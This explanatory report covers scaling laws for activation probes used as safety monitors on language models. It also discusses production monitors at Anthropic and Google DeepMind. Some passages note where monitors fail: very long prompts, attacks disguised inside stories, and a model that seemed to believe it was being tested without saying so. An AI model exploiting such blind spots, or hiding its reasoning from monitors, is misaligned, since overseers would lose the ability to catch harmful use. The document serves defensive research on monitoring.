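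The choice between a last-token probe and an all-layer probe also depends on model size and the number of labels. To test whether their laws could guide this choice in advance, Wu and Wei fitted them to truth probes on the five Qwen2.5 models up to 14B. They predicted that the all-layer probe would overtake the last-token probe at 9,300 labels on the 32B model. The measured curves crossed at 9,100.

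They then drew 200 combinations of model and number of labels at random from all six tasks. Using the laws to choose a probe gave the better one, or one within 0.005 of its error, in 82% of them. Using the last-token probe below 10,000 labels and the all-layer probe above that did so in 68%, and always using the all-layer probe did so in 61%. When the choice based on the laws was wrong, probe error was only 0.006 higher on average, so a developer without small models to test can follow the 10,000-label rule with little increase in error.

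### Forecasting the next size up

To test forecasts of accuracy, Wu and Wei fitted the size law to at least the three smallest models in a family and predicted the probe error of the next larger one. They recorded each prediction before measuring the larger model. Only Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5 and Gemma-4 have enough sizes for this test. With six tasks and two types of probe, it gave 72 predictions at the largest number of labels.

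Of the predictions, 72% fell within 0.02 of the measured error and 97% within 0.05. A straight line of error against the logarithm of model size, drawn through the two largest models in the fit, came within 0.02 in 54% of cases. Predictions improved when the fit included more models. On Qwen2.5, 7 of 12 predictions were within 0.02 when the fit used three sizes, and 10 of 12 when it used six.

A margin of 0.02 is generous when the error is small. The best probes for harmful requests have an error of about 0.01, so a forecast of 0.03 would count as a success despite being three times the actual error. Wu and Wei therefore also scored the predictions by relative error. The law's predictions came within 25% of the measured error in 72% of cases, compared with 49% for assuming that the next model would be no better than the last. They were typically off by 19%, compared with 26% for assuming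 no change. The advantage is modest because neighbouring models are so similar that there is little change to predict.

### Forecasting several sizes up

Predicting across a larger jump in model size is a harder test and closer to what a developer of very large models needs. Wu and Wei fitted the law to Qwen2.5-0.5B, 1.5B and 3B, then used it to predict results for the four larger models, the largest of which has about 24 times as many parameters as the 3B model. The table shows how many predictions fell within 0.02 of the measured values when labels were plentiful.

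| Predicted model | Size law | Assuming no change from 3B |
|---|---|---|
| 7B | 64% | 64% |
| 14B | 73% | 27% |
| 32B | 64% | 27% |
| 72B | 73% | 18% |

The law predicts no better than assuming no change at 7B, where the model often does little better than the 3B one. From 14B up, the law is much more accurate, and its accuracy does not fall as it extrapolates further. For the 32B and 72B models together, 68% of its predictions were within 0.02, compared with 23% for assuming no change. These figures are based on only 22 predictions, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from 9 to 77 percentage points.

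Most of the benefit comes from working on a logarithmic scale. A line through the logarithms of the 1.5B and 3B errors put 59% of the predictions within 0.02, compared with 14% for a line through the errors themselves. A developer could therefore get a usable forecast from only two models, provided neither is unusual.

Forecasts for a limited number of labels are much less reliable. Over whole label curves, from 32 labels up, only 39% of the predictions for 32B and 72B came within 0.02, compared with 9% when assuming no change. The square root in the label law came from a fit to all seven Qwen2.5 models, including the two being predicted, which might have given these predictions an unfair advantage. But fitting the exponent to the smaller models alone gave about the same accuracy. The forecasts are more trustworthy for the error a probe will eventually reach than for how many labels it will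 need to get there.

### More labels or a larger model

The laws can also compare two ways of reducing probe error. Suppose a team has 10,000 labels for truth on each Qwen2.5 model up to 7B and wants an error of 0.13. Wu and Wei's laws, fitted to those models, predict that the 7B model would need 14,900 labels and the 14B model 7,230. They measure cost as parameters (in billions) times labels, which tracks the computing power needed to run the examples through the model:

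- 7B: 7.62 × 14,900 ≈ 113,000
- 14B: 14.77 × 7,230 ≈ 107,000

The laws narrowly favour the 14B model, and the measurements agree that it is cheaper.

Wu and Wei repeated this for 45 cases in which both options could reach the target and one cost at least twice as much as the other. The laws correctly predicted the cheaper option in 33. Two formulas adapted from the scaling laws for language-model training were right in 17 and 20, fewer than random guessing would average. Moving to the larger model once the current learning curve had flattened was right in 26. The comparison leaves out two even simpler rules, always adding labels and always moving up a size, so it's unclear how much of the laws' success comes from one option usually being cheaper.

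In practice, the cost measure would also need to include human labels, which can cost far more than the computing power to process them. Including them would favour the larger model. A team that has to monitor one particular model can choose a larger one to probe only if it runs a separate model to read the conversations.

### Post-trained models

Wu and Wei fitted their main laws to base models, but the public mostly uses post-trained ones. To test whether the laws also held for these, they used last-token truth probes on the post-trained versions of all seven Qwen2.5 models, with up to 100,000 labels. In all 56 combinations of model size and number of labels, the probes' error was lower than the base-model laws predicted, by 0.084 on average.

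Post-training makes the largest difference when the probe has few labels. Refitting the label law to the post-trained models lowers its constant *B* from 281 to 16. For the 7B model with 32 labels, the fitted curves imply that the probe's error falls about 71% of the way from chance to its floor after post-training, compared with 32% before. With 100,000 labels, errors are still 13% to 40% lower than before post-training. One plausible reason is that the probe reads a chat-template token just before the reply would begin, where a judgement about the statement is more useful for a model trained to answer questions.

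In OLMo-3, the gain from post-training is smaller but similar at both sizes. With a million labels, post-training cut the error from 0.111 to 0.096 on the 7B model and from 0.072 to 0.062 on the 32B model. Nearly all of this reduction was present after supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns from example replies.

Forecasts from base models can also be too optimistic. The post-trained Qwen3.5-27B has an error of 0.036, slightly above the 0.032 that the base models' law predicts for its size. That law was fitted to models of 9B and below, so the difference could come from extrapolation instead of post-training.

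Fitting the law to post-trained models from the start is better. When Wu and Wei did this for Qwen2.5, all four predictions for the next size were within 0.02 at 100,000 labels, as were 24 of 32 predictions over whole label curves. When they assumed no change, 2 of 4 and 13 of 32 were within 0.02. These results cover one task, one type of probe and one model family.

### Mixture-of-experts models

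Many large models are mixture-of-experts models, which contain many alternative blocks of parameters and send each token through only a few of them. Such a model has two sizes, its total number of parameters and the number active for each token, and it isn't obvious which one to use in the size law.

Two of the mixture-of-experts models that Wu and Wei probed for truth belong to families with a fitted law for ordinary (dense) models.

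| Model | Total / active parameters | Law's error at total size | Measured error | Law's error at active size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 34.7B / 3B | 0.028 | 0.044 | 0.089 |
| Gemma-4 26B-A4B | 25.8B / 4B | 0.056 | 0.071 | 0.131 |

Both measured errors fall between the two predictions. According to each family's law, a dense model with the same probe error would have about 13B parameters for the Qwen model and 15B for the Gemma one. On a logarithmic scale, both of these sizes are closer to the model's total size than to its active size. But two models of similar size are not enough to establish a rule for converting to an equivalent dense size, and much larger models often activate a different share of their parameters.

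### A trillion parameters

The largest dense model in these tests has 72B parameters, and the largest models in use are probably far bigger. As an untested illustration, the size law for truth on Qwen2.5 can be extended to a trillion parameters:

probe error = 0.147 × 1,000^(−0.216) ≈ 0.033

This is almost 14 times the size of the largest model in the fit, so the result depends heavily on whether the slope, α, stays the same. The next table extrapolates from the fitted error of 0.058 at 72B using different slopes.

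| Assumption beyond 72B | Probe error at a trillion parameters |
|---|---|
| α = 0.405, as in Qwen3.5 | 0.020 |
| α = 0.216, as in Qwen2.5 | 0.033 |
| α = 0.104, as in Ministral-3 | 0.044 |
| No further improvement | 0.058 |

The estimates differ by almost a factor of three, even though every row starts at the same point. If the trillion-parameter model were a mixture of experts with 50B active parameters, the Qwen2.5 law would give from 0.033 to 0.063, depending on which parameter count one used. A company with its own family of small models could narrow the range considerably by fitting the law to them instead of using Qwen's slope.

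### Why AUROC is not enough

Suppose a monitor checks a million exchanges a day and flags 0.1% of the harmless ones, which produces about 1,000 false alarms. If 100 of the exchanges were harmful and the monitor caught 80 of them, only about 7% of its alarms would be correct.

AUROC averages over all possible thresholds, most of which would produce far too many false alarms to use. Two probes with the same AUROC of 0.95 can therefore perform very differently at a usable threshold. A probe that ranks 90% of harmful exchanges above every harmless one, and the remaining 10% at random, catches 90% of harmful exchanges at a 0.1% false-positive rate. Another probe might catch none at that rate because it ranks 5% of harmless exchanges above every harmful one and the rest below.

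Wu and Wei checked whether their laws also describe the share of positive examples missed at false-positive rates of 1% and 0.1%. The typical deviation for the all-layer probe was 0.022 to 0.058 at the 1% rate and 0.011 to 0.033 at 0.1%, similar to the deviations for probe error. The laws were fitted to models already measured, so these deviations don't show how well the laws forecast. The fit at 0.1% may be good partly because the miss rates are so high that they have little room to vary. Each test set has 18,000 negative examples, so the threshold at 0.1% depends on only 18 of them.

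If both classes' scores follow normal distributions with the same spread, the trillion-parameter forecast of a 0.033 error means that a monitor would catch roughly 31% of positive examples at a 0.1% false-positive rate. The table's other errors correspond to catching between 19% and 43%, which is still too few for a monitor to work alone.

Ordinary traffic should be easier to classify than Wu and Wei's examples, because their negative examples are near-copies of the positive ones, while most real conversations look nothing like an attack. Harmless requests that closely resemble attacks are still a problem. A 0.1% false-positive rate over all users could hide a much higher rate for groups such as chemists or security researchers.

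### Anthropic's two-stage monitor

Developers deal with false alarms by having a second model check the exchanges that a probe flags, instead of refusing those requests outright. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Anthropic built to stop its models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An all-layer probe scores every exchange as the model writes its reply. When the score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a separate language model trained as a classifier, and the system combines the two scores to make the final decision.

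Each training label covers a whole exchange, but harmful exchanges often start harmlessly. If every token counted equally in the loss, the probe would learn to flag harmless openings. Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the probe's scores over 16 tokens and weight each position's loss by the exponential of the averaged score. If two positions have averaged scores of 2 and −2, they get 98% and 2% of the weight. The harmless opening of a harmful exchange then has little effect on the loss, while a confident false alarm in a harmless exchange increases it a lot.

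From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, the system ran on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, but its decisions had no effect. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the full system would have refused 0.05%. It used about one-fortieth of the compute needed to run a language-model classifier on all traffic.

An imperfect probe is much more useful when the first stage can have a high false-positive rate. Under the same assumption of normal distributions, the probe on the trillion-parameter model that caught 31% at a 0.1% false-positive rate would catch 84% at 5.5%. The other 16% would never reach the second stage, so the whole system could catch at most 84%.

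People paid to break the production system found one serious weakness in an estimated 1,736 hours of attempts, but no method that drew detailed answers to all eight target questions. In a separate test on recorded attacks, Cunningham and colleagues used the probe alone, with its threshold set to flag 0.1% of ordinary chatbot conversations. Only about 1.4% of the attacks succeeded, which supports the idea that everyday traffic is much easier to clear than near-copies of harmful requests. But the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the language-model classifiers did.

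Anthropic's probe did worse whenever it read fewer layers, and training it on more than about a quarter of the data did not help. The tests on recorded attacks used a probe on Claude Sonnet 4, while the production probe reads Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model it guards. Anthropic therefore seems to have used the same method to train a new probe on the new model's activations, rather than reusing the old probe's weights.

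### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect prompts asking Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. Their findings informed the probes that Google now runs on Gemini. When choosing thresholds, the team weighted false alarms on ordinary prompts ten times as heavily as missed attacks.

Their main difficulty was prompt length. They trained most probes on short prompts, then tested them on prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens.

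| Monitor | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long ordinary prompts | Disguised attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 47.6% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 14.2% |
| Attention probe, highest 10-token window | 3.0% | 1.2% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a classifier | 6.1% | 0.7% | 20.7% |

Averaging token scores fails because the many harmless tokens outweigh a short attack. If 100 attack tokens score 10 and 900,000 harmless tokens score −1, the average is about −0.999. Taking the highest moving average finds the attack, but a long harmless prompt is also more likely to produce a high score by chance. The probe Kramár and colleagues selected passes each activation through a small neural network and learns which tokens to weight within a 10-token window, so it isn't a linear probe.

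A forecast based on short texts would not have predicted this problem. Wu and Wei's all-layer probe uses at most 512 tokens of each example. Long texts are difficult even at much smaller scales. Alpman and Altun trained probes on short texts and tested them on documents of 4,000 tokens. Even without transfer between models, the AUROC was only about 0.77, below the 0.84 of a classifier that just counts words.

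Kramár and colleagues also combined the probe with a language model. The probe classified the clear cases and passed the rest, about 8% of prompts, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination made fewer weighted errors than either alone, although the error bars are wide. Attacks disguised inside stories remained hard for every monitor to detect.

We can't tell from the two companies' results which type of probe is best. Kramár and colleagues probed one layer from the middle of the model and did not test probes that read all layers. They also monitored only what users send, not the model's replies.

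### Monitors that describe activations in words

A probe detects only the concept its labels define. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) built a tool that describes activations in words and needs no labels, the kind Vitenko transferred between Qwen3 models. In pre-release checks on Claude Opus 4.6, the tool's descriptions revealed cases where the model seemed to believe it was being tested but did not say so.

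Anthropic's interpretability team now concentrates on work that can help with safety soon, including monitors that read activations (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Anthropic already runs production monitors built on tools that translate activations into text, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

Small models are less useful for planning this kind of monitor. The tool's two models start as copies of the model they explain, so a larger model needs larger and more expensive copies. Vitenko found that a tool built for a small model can be transferred to a larger one, but it works much less well there. No published law predicts how accurate the tool's descriptions will be at a given model size.

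### Concepts that small models lack

All these forecasts assume that the small models represent the concept at least weakly. This is true for Wu and Wei's six tasks, since even the probe on the 0.5B model does much better than chance on each. The forecasting tests therefore provide little evidence about abilities that appear only in larger models.

Ravulapalli and Chadha's Pythia results show the danger of extrapolating from small models. Probes on the 160M and 410M models had near-chance accuracy, so a power law fitted to them would have been almost flat and would not have predicted the jump in accuracy at 1B.

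Poor results on small models can also make an achievable target look out of reach. With a million labels, Wu and Wei's all-layer probe reached an error of 0.05 on prompt injection only in the 32B and 72B models. A team that tested models only up to 3B would not have seen an error that low, though it might have inferred from a fitted slope that one was possible.

Small models may lack the behaviours that most worry developers. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A team couldn't develop a probe for such hidden reasoning on a model that isn't capable of it. Labels may also not carry over from one model to another, as Alpman and Altun found for prompts that make a model change its answer to please the user.

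A sensible precaution is to start the fit at the smallest model whose probe clearly beats a word-only classifier, and to make no forecast if fewer than three sizes remain. If only the largest model shows the behaviour, the examples have to come from that model. Large models tend to need fewer labels, so a few dozen good examples might be enough to train a useful probe. Finding that many real cases of a rare behaviour such as deliberate sabotage could be harder than training the probe.
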